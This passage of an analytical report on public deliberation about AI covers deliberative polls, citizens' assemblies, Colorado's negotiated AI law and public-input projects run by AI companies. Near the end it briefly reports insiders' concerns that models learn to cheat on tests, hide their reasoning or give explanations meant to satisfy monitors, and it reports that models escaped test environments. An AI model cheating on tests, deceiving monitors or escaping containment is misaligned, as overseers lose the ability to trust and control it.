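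Fishkin and colleagues asked participants and controls how important climate change was to their votes and which party should control Congress. The two answers were hardly related among controls, but participants who considered climate change more important were more likely to favour the Democrats, who support more climate action. Compared with controls who gave the same answer about climate change, participants who called it extremely important were 10% more likely to want a Democratic Congress, and those who considered it unimportant were 23% less likely. The researchers found no such difference for crime or the state of democracy, which the participants had not discussed.

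A year later, participants seemed to connect the issue more closely with their choice of party, although taking part did not by itself strongly affect which party they preferred. Any effect lasting that long after one online event is remarkable. But the 23% is hard to interpret, because people rated the issue's importance after the event. Someone who still considers the climate unimportant after discussing it for days is probably a firm sceptic, whereas the unconcerned controls would include many people who had never given it much thought. So these two groups may have differed in their politics before the event.

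Fishkin and colleagues also tested whether greater worry about climate change, knowledge of it and belief in it explained the result. These changes had made the climate more important to people's votes, but the evidence that they affected which party people wanted in Congress was less consistent. These findings rely on what people told a pollster, not on how they voted. They also concern the link between an issue and a vote, so they don't measure how much of the shift on the 66 questions lasted. The chatbot forum had only two surveys, so it is not known whether the Brazilian participants continued to object to secret data use in the months that followed.

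### AI as the moderator

Software moderated the small groups in the 2021 climate poll and in the forums of October 2023 and November 2025. The Stanford platform manages a queue of speakers, who each had 45 seconds per turn in the climate poll. It also encourages quiet members to talk and steps in when someone is abusive. The group makes some decisions itself, such as whether it has discussed a proposal enough to move on. Without paid moderators, organisers could let far more people deliberate. Fishkin and colleagues report that participants rate the platform at least as highly as events with human moderators, but these ratings come from different people at different events.

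People who have not tried deliberation with AI assistance are less keen on it. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch gave 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or keeping the discussion civil. Each person, surveyed in February 2025, read six descriptions, three randomly attributed to AI and three to humans. When a task was attributed to AI, people's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower, on a scale where the average answer was 3.95, and they rated the likely quality of the deliberation 0.29 points lower.

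The drop of 0.30 is small, about 0.15 standard deviations. People who saw great risks in AI minded an AI moderator most, while those who saw great benefits did not mind. If worried people decline an invitation to deliberate about AI because a machine will run the discussion, the organisers lose the participants whose concerns they most need to hear. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that their respondents only imagined taking part and that experience might make them more positive, but people usually have to accept or decline an invitation before they have that experience.

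AI can also help before the discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to talk to a chatbot that helped them think through their own views, to reflect alone, or to do neither. Using the chatbot improved the discussions that followed by 0.31 standard deviations compared with no reflection and 0.27 compared with reflection alone. Groups that had used it justified their arguments more fully and showed more respect for counterarguments, and the benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. The chatbot was instructed not to steer people towards any opinion.

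*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) goes further by replacing the other human participants with an AI model. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A control group, made up of a quarter of the participants, talked about travel. The rest discussed policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the chatbot forum, for an average of ten minutes.

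Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to change in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so the effect came from the subject of the conversation rather than from contact with a chatbot. But the conversations did not bring opinions closer together. In the original deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. After the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points wider, which is effectively no change. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group.

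Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a person with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this. A simpler possibility is that people converge because they meet someone who disagrees with them, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not provide. Ten minutes with a chatbot is also much less than a weekend of deliberation. A chatbot may be a cheap substitute for a deliberative poll for finding out which arguments convince people, but on this evidence it is a poor one for reducing disagreement.

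### Objections and the organisers' replies

Critics can object that whoever writes the briefing influences the result. A control group does not rule this out, because its members never see the briefing. A slanted briefing would change only the participants' views, and the change would look like an effect of deliberation. In the climate poll, almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change, which a sceptic might well find suspicious.

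Fishkin and colleagues reply that they did not try to persuade anyone, that the briefings gave arguments on both sides and that the expert panels were balanced. Some results support them. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power stations, and most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. Outside organisations, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, also checked the material for the November 2025 forum. Hewitt and colleagues admire the method enough to use it as a standard for chatbots, but they concede that nobody can select information from a completely neutral position. Organisers could measure how much the selection affects opinions by giving randomly chosen groups briefings written by different teams.

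Dropout is a more technical objection but perhaps more damaging. In the chatbot forum, only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Attending a weekend event takes far more commitment than filling in a form, so the participants were probably the keenest volunteers and the controls a broader mix. Chang and colleagues reply that the two groups were similar in age, sex and education, and had given similar answers in the first survey. This holds fairly well for Brazil, Spain and the United States. In Germany, the groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum. They call these differences small, but the largest was 1.1 points, more than any effect the forum had in Germany. Of the people invited, the organisers sent the second survey only to those who attended. Had they also sent it to the 2,429 who did not, they could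 have compared everyone they invited with the controls, which would have removed most of the problem.

The low turnout, fewer than one in ten of the people in the first survey, also weakens the claim that the results represent whole countries. About 60% of the American participants had already used a chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that they were more interested in technology than most Americans. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, sex and education, but that does not correct for interest in technology.

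The last objection concerns the agenda. Meta chose the four countries and had an obvious interest in the subject of how chatbots should treat their users. Participants could say whether a chatbot should remember conversations, but the 36 proposals did not include slowing the release of such products or requiring government licences for them. The organisers can point to the advisory committee, the participants' right to put their own questions to the experts and, since 2025, the involvement of several companies. These are good safeguards against a one-sided discussion of the chosen proposals, but they do much less to prevent other proposals from being left out, and six companies may have the same reasons as one to omit something.

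Public authorities can set a different agenda from technology companies. California planned a deliberation for June 2026 in which a random sample of residents would discuss the economic effects of AI. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece by a supporter of the scheme, gives examples of the choices, such as whether to tax the AI industry or protect the state's lead in it. A technology company would be unlikely to ask that question, but a state government that depends on the industry's taxes isn't neutral either.

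## Case reports of citizens' assemblies and a negotiated law

A citizens' assembly, unlike a deliberative poll, produces recommendations that people in power can accept, reject or ignore. In 2024, Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI and an Irish citizens' jury considered AI in health care. In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center, part of the federal technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives figures for each stage of recruitment, which show where people dropped out.

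### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

The Swiss Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over, balanced by age and sex. The organisers wrote to each person, asking them to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and say whether they would like to join the assembly.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | – | – |
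| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Were willing and free to come for four days | 177 | 24.1% | 75.9% |
| Took part | 40 | 22.6% | 77.4% |

The final drop in numbers was mostly because the organisers had places for only 40 people, but by then 97.5% of the people they had written to were no longer candidates. Those who volunteered also differed somewhat from those who only answered the questions. On the political scale, 0 is the far left and 10 the far right.

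| | Respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Place themselves at 0–3 | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Place themselves at 4–7 | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Place themselves at 8–10 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

To correct for this, the organisers used a weighted random draw. They set targets for age, sex, education and politics, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group as close as possible to all the targets at once. When someone declined, they drew a replacement in the same way.

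The effect is clearest for education. About 87 of the 177 volunteers had been to university. A simple draw would have picked about 20 of them, but the assembly had 15. A volunteer who had been to university therefore had about a 17% chance of ending up in the assembly, compared with about 28% for any other volunteer.

The weighting worked less well for political position, although the percentages exaggerate the problem. Only three of the 37 members who gave their position were at 8–10, and one more would have brought that share almost back to its level among respondents. The share at 0–3, already a little high among the volunteers, rose further.

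Weighting could not correct for the largest loss, the nine in ten people who never replied. The report compares the volunteers and members only with the 734 respondents, who were themselves self-selected. The organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew little about AI, so the assembly may have lacked such people. Members were also unusually regular voters. The organisers could have balanced the assembly by feelings about AI too, since the questionnaire had asked about them, but they did not include this in their criteria.

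### Four days and twenty proposals

The assembly met on two weekends. On the first day members agreed on rules for their discussions and heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center. They also talked to two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. On the second day they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and sorted their concerns into eight groups. Two weeks later they cut the eight groups to five and set objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, settled disagreements by vote and edited the final text together on a large screen, all without using AI.

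Members made 20 proposals, though the English translation includes only 19. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI practices, a task force on cybercrime, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted more money for scouts, sports clubs and theatres, so that people would keep meeting in person. Other proposals were much vaguer. For example, members asked society to "develop and adopt protective measures" for the world of work, which almost any employer or ministry could say it was already doing.

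Loss of control was a common concern in the questionnaire but barely features in the proposals. Of the respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of at most two priorities for Swiss policy. None of the printed proposals deals with loss of control directly, although the members' preamble calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. The members may have decided that jobs and cybercrime were more urgent. They may also have had little information on the subject, since the sessions the report describes covered the history and workings of AI, data security and digital sovereignty, but not loss of control.

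The organisers' possible conflict of interest is another difficulty. EPFL hosted the assembly, its AI Center helped to pay for it, and the Center's co-director was the main expert on both days of hearings. One of the proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL first among the examples. This doesn't mean that anyone steered the members. Universities were already the institutions that respondents trusted most, and in an exit survey 39 members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average. But members couldn't judge what the organisers had left out. Inviting a second, independent expert on how AI works would have been a simple precaution.

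Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the beginning. The change was statistically significant, but the assembly had no control group, and the organisers wrote the report.

No authority seems to have promised the members an answer. They hoped their proposals would be "well received", and the organisers described them as a basis for further academic and political discussion. When the report came out in February 2026, EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* quoted Salathé's hope of extending the process to all of Switzerland. The federal government does not appear to have responded since. That is disappointing for people who gave up two weekends, but the government had not asked for their advice.

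### Ireland's proposed assembly

An Irish assembly would start with a stronger mandate. According to *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (Oireachtas, 2025), the houses of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, establish citizens' assemblies by resolution, and the assemblies then work independently of the government. Ireland has used them for subjects including constitutional questions and climate policy.

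The parliament's committee on AI also wants a citizens' assembly. RTÉ reported that the committee held hearings from June to November 2025 and published 85 recommendations in December. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* includes in its list of these a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, to give the public a say in policy and ethics.

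The lower house, the Dáil, debated the recommendations on 26 February 2026. Malcolm Byrne, who chairs the committee, repeated the call, and the opposition member Darren O'Rourke said the discussion had to move beyond "the echo chambers of experts". Niamh Smyth, the junior minister who answered for the government, called a "civic open discussion" a "really good idea" but did not commit the government to holding one (Oireachtas, 2026). The motion asked the house only to take note of the report.

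The committee called for an assembly again in its second report on 9 June. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that earlier assemblies had created real momentum for action. A week later the prime minister, Micheál Martin, took 20 questions on AI strategy together. In the Oireachtas (2026) record, he proposed a forum on AI at work for the government, unions and employers, but no assembly. Byrne did not mention an assembly either and spent his turn on a proposed social media ban for under-16s.

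In October, Martin was still talking about the forum and his enterprise minister mentioned a new cabinet subcommittee on AI, according to LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026). In November, The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026) reported that Geoghegan was again proposing a citizens' assembly.

Almost a year after the first recommendation, the government had praised the idea without acting on it. But Byrne said that the national AI strategy included many of the committee's recommendations, and Smyth said that many were already under way. Byrne and Geoghegan both belong to governing parties, so the disagreement is not simply between government and opposition.

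The workplace forum is a poor substitute. Unions and employers can negotiate about retraining and redundancies, but they don't represent schoolchildren, pensioners or disabled people outside work, whose evidence the committee had made sure to hear. A forum is also easier for a government to handle, because the government knows roughly what unions and employers will ask for. Forty or a hundred people chosen by lot are less predictable, which may be one reason for the delay, though ministers have not said so.

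### Colorado's first attempt to compromise

In Colorado, organised interests negotiated over an existing law, which the OECD would call bargaining rather than deliberation. The state passed its AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law in the country, in May 2024 to stop AI systems from discriminating. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly, and technology companies said it would force developers to leave.

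A task force led by the law's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, looked for changes that everyone could accept. The newsletter Byte Back described the task force's last hearing on 31 January 2025. Members had split into a bloc of industry representatives and a bloc of public-interest groups, and they argued about whether small firms should be exempt. One member suggested different duties for firms of different sizes, while Representative Titone, the vice-chair, thought a company's impact mattered more than its size. She gave the example of Pied Piper, the start-up in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, because it has a small staff and millions of users.

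They also argued about disclosure. Industry members feared that explaining how their systems worked would give away secrets to competitors and to China. The other bloc replied that it only wanted enough information to check that companies were obeying the law.

The task force's final report sorted the issues by how close the two blocs were to agreement. They agreed on a "handful of relatively minor" changes, which the report did not identify. They firmly disagreed about most of the important issues: trade secrets, small businesses, the right to appeal, the attorney general's power to make rules, the duty of care, and the meaning of "substantial factor". That phrase determined how much an AI system had to contribute to a decision before the law applied.

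Rodriguez kept talking to both sides, but he dropped his amending bill in the spring of 2025 because few people on either side supported it. In a special session later that year, two rival bills failed because of disagreement over who should be liable for violations. Legislators instead postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026.

### The agreement of March 2026

In October 2025 Governor Polis convened a group of business, education and consumer advocates, without ordinary residents like those in Stanford's deliberation that month. The group met in private. Five months later it unanimously agreed on a replacement for Colorado's AI law, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

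Consumers would get notice when a company used an automated system for an important decision about them. If the decision went against them, the company would have 30 days to explain the system's part in it. They could correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Companies got protection from lawsuits. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and a company would have 90 days to correct a violation before facing a fine. If a system's developer and the company using it were both at fault, each would be liable for its own share. Developers would not be liable when customers used a system in ways it was not meant for.

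The legislature passed a bill along these lines with broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The law covers automated tools only when they "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

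The new law leaves out much of the old one. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination has gone. Risk management programmes and annual impact assessments are no longer compulsory, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). If an automated system turns someone down for a flat, they can find out why and ask for a human review, but this law no longer requires the landlord to check beforehand whether the system treats some groups of applicants unfairly.

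### What changed between the two groups

| | Task force | Working group |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law | Polis, who had signed it reluctantly and wanted it revised |
| Meetings | Hearings that outsiders could follow | Behind closed doors |
| Job | To report on possible changes | To end the stalemate |
| Time before the 2024 law took effect | A year | Three months at the time of the agreement |
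| Result | A few minor points of agreement | A unanimous plan |

The approaching deadline probably helped, but legislators had faced one in 2025 and postponed it. Who was in the group may have mattered more. Polis picked the members, and unanimity is easier to reach when someone who wants a deal chooses the negotiators. The site The Sum & Substance names only one of them, Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber also publishes the site, so the fullest account of the negotiations comes from one of the parties.

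Negotiators who meet in private can offer concessions without first defending each one to their supporters, but nobody else can find out what they traded. Meeting in private doesn't guarantee agreement, as Schumer's forums in Washington showed.

Political pressure had also grown. The Trump administration had criticised the 2024 law, and some people blamed the law when Palantir, a large data company, decided in February 2026 to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also mentions a federal executive order against state AI laws. The courts became involved too late to explain the agreement, since Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, dates the federal court order that blocked enforcement of the 2024 law to 27 April, a month after the working group had finished. That court order may still have helped the bill through the legislature. The bill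 also omitted a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

Nearly all this pressure was on the side that wanted a strong law. Consumer and civil rights groups could hold out for the 2024 version, but legislators might postpone it again or the federal government might override it. The groups may have preferred a weaker law that took effect to a stronger one that never did. This is a guess about their reasons, but it fits the terms they accepted. If it is right, they agreed because their alternatives had got worse, and nobody need have changed their mind about what a good law would contain.

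Furman gives more credit to the discussions, saying that members talked through their differences and found common ground on each issue. The earlier talks were probably useful too, since the task force had already identified appeals and definitions as major obstacles, and the working group concentrated on those two issues and liability. But the two sides had also talked for most of 2025 without result, so talking was not enough by itself. The leader, the members, the secrecy, the deadline and the political pressure all changed within about a year, so their effects can't be separated. The case shows that a negotiated text can become law with its main terms intact, but not whether Polis would have got a different law by drafting one himself.

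### The dispute over the rules

The working group had left some of the hardest questions to the attorney general, who had until the end of 2026 to write detailed rules. His department published a draft in August and a revised one in October, and received hundreds of comments.

At a hearing on 26 October, people disagreed about when a system "materially influences" a decision, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). For example, if a program recommends rejecting an applicant and a manager independently reaches the same conclusion, it is debatable whether the program influenced the outcome. The task force could not settle much the same question about the earlier phrase, "substantial factor", which the unanimous agreement replaced.

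The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the draft went beyond the law, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The department had already declined to delay the 1 January 2027 start date, saying instead that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

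Crenshaw also acknowledged that the October draft made constructive changes in response to comments from September. This is better evidence that officials used the comments than Colombia or the United States offered after their national consultations, because it comes from a critic who had compared the drafts and still wanted more changes.

The department adopted the rules on 19 November, including at least one that could please consumer groups. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company must support its decision with specific evidence if it refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable.

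The law may still not take effect on time. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until 17 December, to ask a judge to block the law. If it does, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the judge rules.

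## Case reports from AI companies

AI companies are parties to disputes like Colorado's, but they also ask the public for advice on their own products. They can act on that advice without waiting for a legislature, so if dialogue changes anything quickly, it should change these products.

### How Anthropic turned votes into training principles

Anthropic trains Claude partly by a method called Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles, the constitution. During training the model drafts pairs of answers, an AI model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns from these choices which kind of answer to give. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

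A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The team screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore lacked the people who knew least about AI, as the Swiss assembly had.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They read each other's statements but did not discuss them or get a balanced briefing, so the process was closer to a survey than to deliberation.

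The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

To choose among the rest, software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one of 708 people and one of 386. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed:

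score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 79% of all voters support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement with 87% support in both groups scores 0.757. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, so only the second statement would get in.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly true, because the scoring allowed the smaller group to block what the larger one wanted. But it doesn't protect a minority in this way if its members are spread across both groups, as disabled people may well be.

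The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, because they had not adapted the training to a longer or shorter list. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more weight on balanced, objective answers and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also described what the model should do more often than what it should avoid.

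### How the resulting model differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

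The last two rows use a points system like the one for ranking chess players, in which a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the final score "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model people judged to be safer, though the difference is small either way.

The models differed more on a test of social stereotypes. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The models also handled some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public-constitution model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public-constitution model declined more often to answer questions about political opinions.

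Because only the constitutions varied, they probably caused these differences. It is less certain that the model does what the public asked for, since Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether it followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated this. The participants also never said what the model should do when two principles conflict, so it resolved such conflicts without their guidance.

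The public model was an experiment, but the research had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research on respect for disability rights.

### What OpenAI asked, adopted and refused

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it published a fuller exercise in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

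Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

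The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. That training could therefore account for some of its agreement with participants.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether the changes brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against people's written reasons. The researcher noticed that people would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, the second method would not work for a million people, because no researcher could read that many responses.

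Staff then reviewed the proposals. According to LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content, refused to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups because of the risk of targeted persuasion, and postponed a decision on erotica.

The refusal can be defended, because OpenAI has reason to consider what happens if a campaign sends a million tailored messages, while a participant ranking four answers to one prompt does not. But OpenAI did not go back to the participants to ask whether they would still want the change if they knew about the risk, or whether the wording it adopted matched what they had meant. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy, so the public could influence a model's default behaviour more easily than its basic limits.

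OpenAI published the data and explained its reasons, which is more than Colombia or the United States did after their consultations. OpenAI has since said it is investing in such feedback, but it does not appear to have published results from a second round.

### Meta's forums and the question of who decides

Meta has held more elaborate forums than either company, but it is harder to find out what it did with the results. The accounts of the 2024 and 2025 forums by Stanford CDDRL and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describe what participants wanted but do not name a product that Meta changed as a result. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, said that technology serves people better when it reflects their feedback. Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the participants' views underscored "the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere heard support for what it was already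 doing. Meta may have made changes that it has not announced.

The forums can also benefit a company that ignores the advice. After the 2024 forum, the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

The obvious complaint about all these projects is that the company chooses the question and may ignore the answer. Anthropic left the most room for unexpected answers by letting people write their own statements, although a demand to stop training stronger models would presumably have counted as irrelevant. OpenAI chose every prompt, and as in Meta's forums, nobody asked the participants when a company should release a powerful model or whether it should build one. Those questions matter far more than a chatbot's behavior to anyone who fears losing control of AI.

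The companies can reasonably reply that somebody has to choose a question, and that a narrow one about chatbot behaviour gives engineers an answer they can use. They can add that advice from 1,000 people who had little time to think shouldn't bind a company that knows of dangers those people did not consider. And outsiders can see when a company departs from what people said, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their data.

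But publication only exposes a company that ignores the public, without penalizing it. Under Frazier's proposal, a company that rejected the citizens' constitutions would lose federal contracts. An easier first step would be for an outside body to set the questions and for the company to promise beforehand to answer every recommendation.

### AI agents that stand in for people

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago want to involve many more people in AI policy by having AI agents speak for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent interviews a person and then argues for their views in a discussion with other agents. Another model drafts the policy. The agents could attend more discussions than a person has time for, deal with technical subjects, and consider confidential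 information that a company would not show the public.

The researchers tested this on 746 Americans, who divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. Everyone tried three procedures in random order and rated each out of ten.

| Procedure | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents that play other people | 7.6 |
| An agent represents the person in the discussion | 6.9 |
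| One AI model interviews the person and writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ratings in the table the agents closed 0.8 of the 1.5 points, or 53%. Participants considered the agents about as fair as taking part themselves.

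None of the three procedures included a second person. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but they had not had such a discussion in the study.

A larger experiment, with 5,947 simulated discussions on behalf of invented people, suggested a more serious problem, which is that someone who knows how to instruct an agent could get more than a fair share of the result. Agents had more influence on the final budget if their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. So did agents that spoke later, and agents built on Claude had more influence than those built on four rival models. Designers could limit the length of messages and give everyone the same model, but they can't easily forbid agents from being stubborn, because some people do hold strong views.

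The agents also agreed too easily. When they had to write a policy in words, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. Organisers would learn little from such agents about where the public disagrees.

If the agents discuss a company's confidential information, the people they represent cannot read the discussion to check what their agents said. They would have to trust whoever runs the system, which may be the company itself. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

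### What employees can say

People inside AI companies know more than anyone else about unreleased models, but they are often less free than outsiders to discuss them. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but moderate their language in the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, the best-informed people are more worried than the public debate suggests. His account is one person's impression of private conversations, though Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

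Axios published a broader account on 24 November, based on information from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees doubt that the companies can safely release their strongest models. Their two main worries were that models rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

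Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some staff think the problems can be fixed, while others want their employers to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold models back even at a cost. It had already delayed training one recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

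Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't show what share of the staff agrees. They are anonymous, so nobody can question them about what they saw. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

The companies disclose some failures. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments, and both paused some evaluations (Fortune, 2026). But outsiders mostly depend on the companies to decide what to disclose.

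Independent evaluators who work inside a company could reduce this dependence, and Anthropic and later OpenAI agreed to admit them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises these commitments but thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

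### When competitors talk about slowing down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so several companies might prefer to slow down together. American antitrust law makes this risky. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors and that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to produce or innovate less.

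On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to develop its most advanced models more slowly until safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly voiced support the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

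The plaintiffs also cite as evidence a statement that senior employees of several AI companies had addressed to the government two months earlier, in July. The employees described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. Even if the plaintiffs lose, company lawyers may advise staff to sign fewer statements.

It is unclear whether the companies made an agreement. The events in the Associated Press report are public statements, and executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything. But the plaintiffs' concern should be taken seriously. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that private agreements between profit-making companies should not control AI safety, and many people who want AI to slow down would agree with him.

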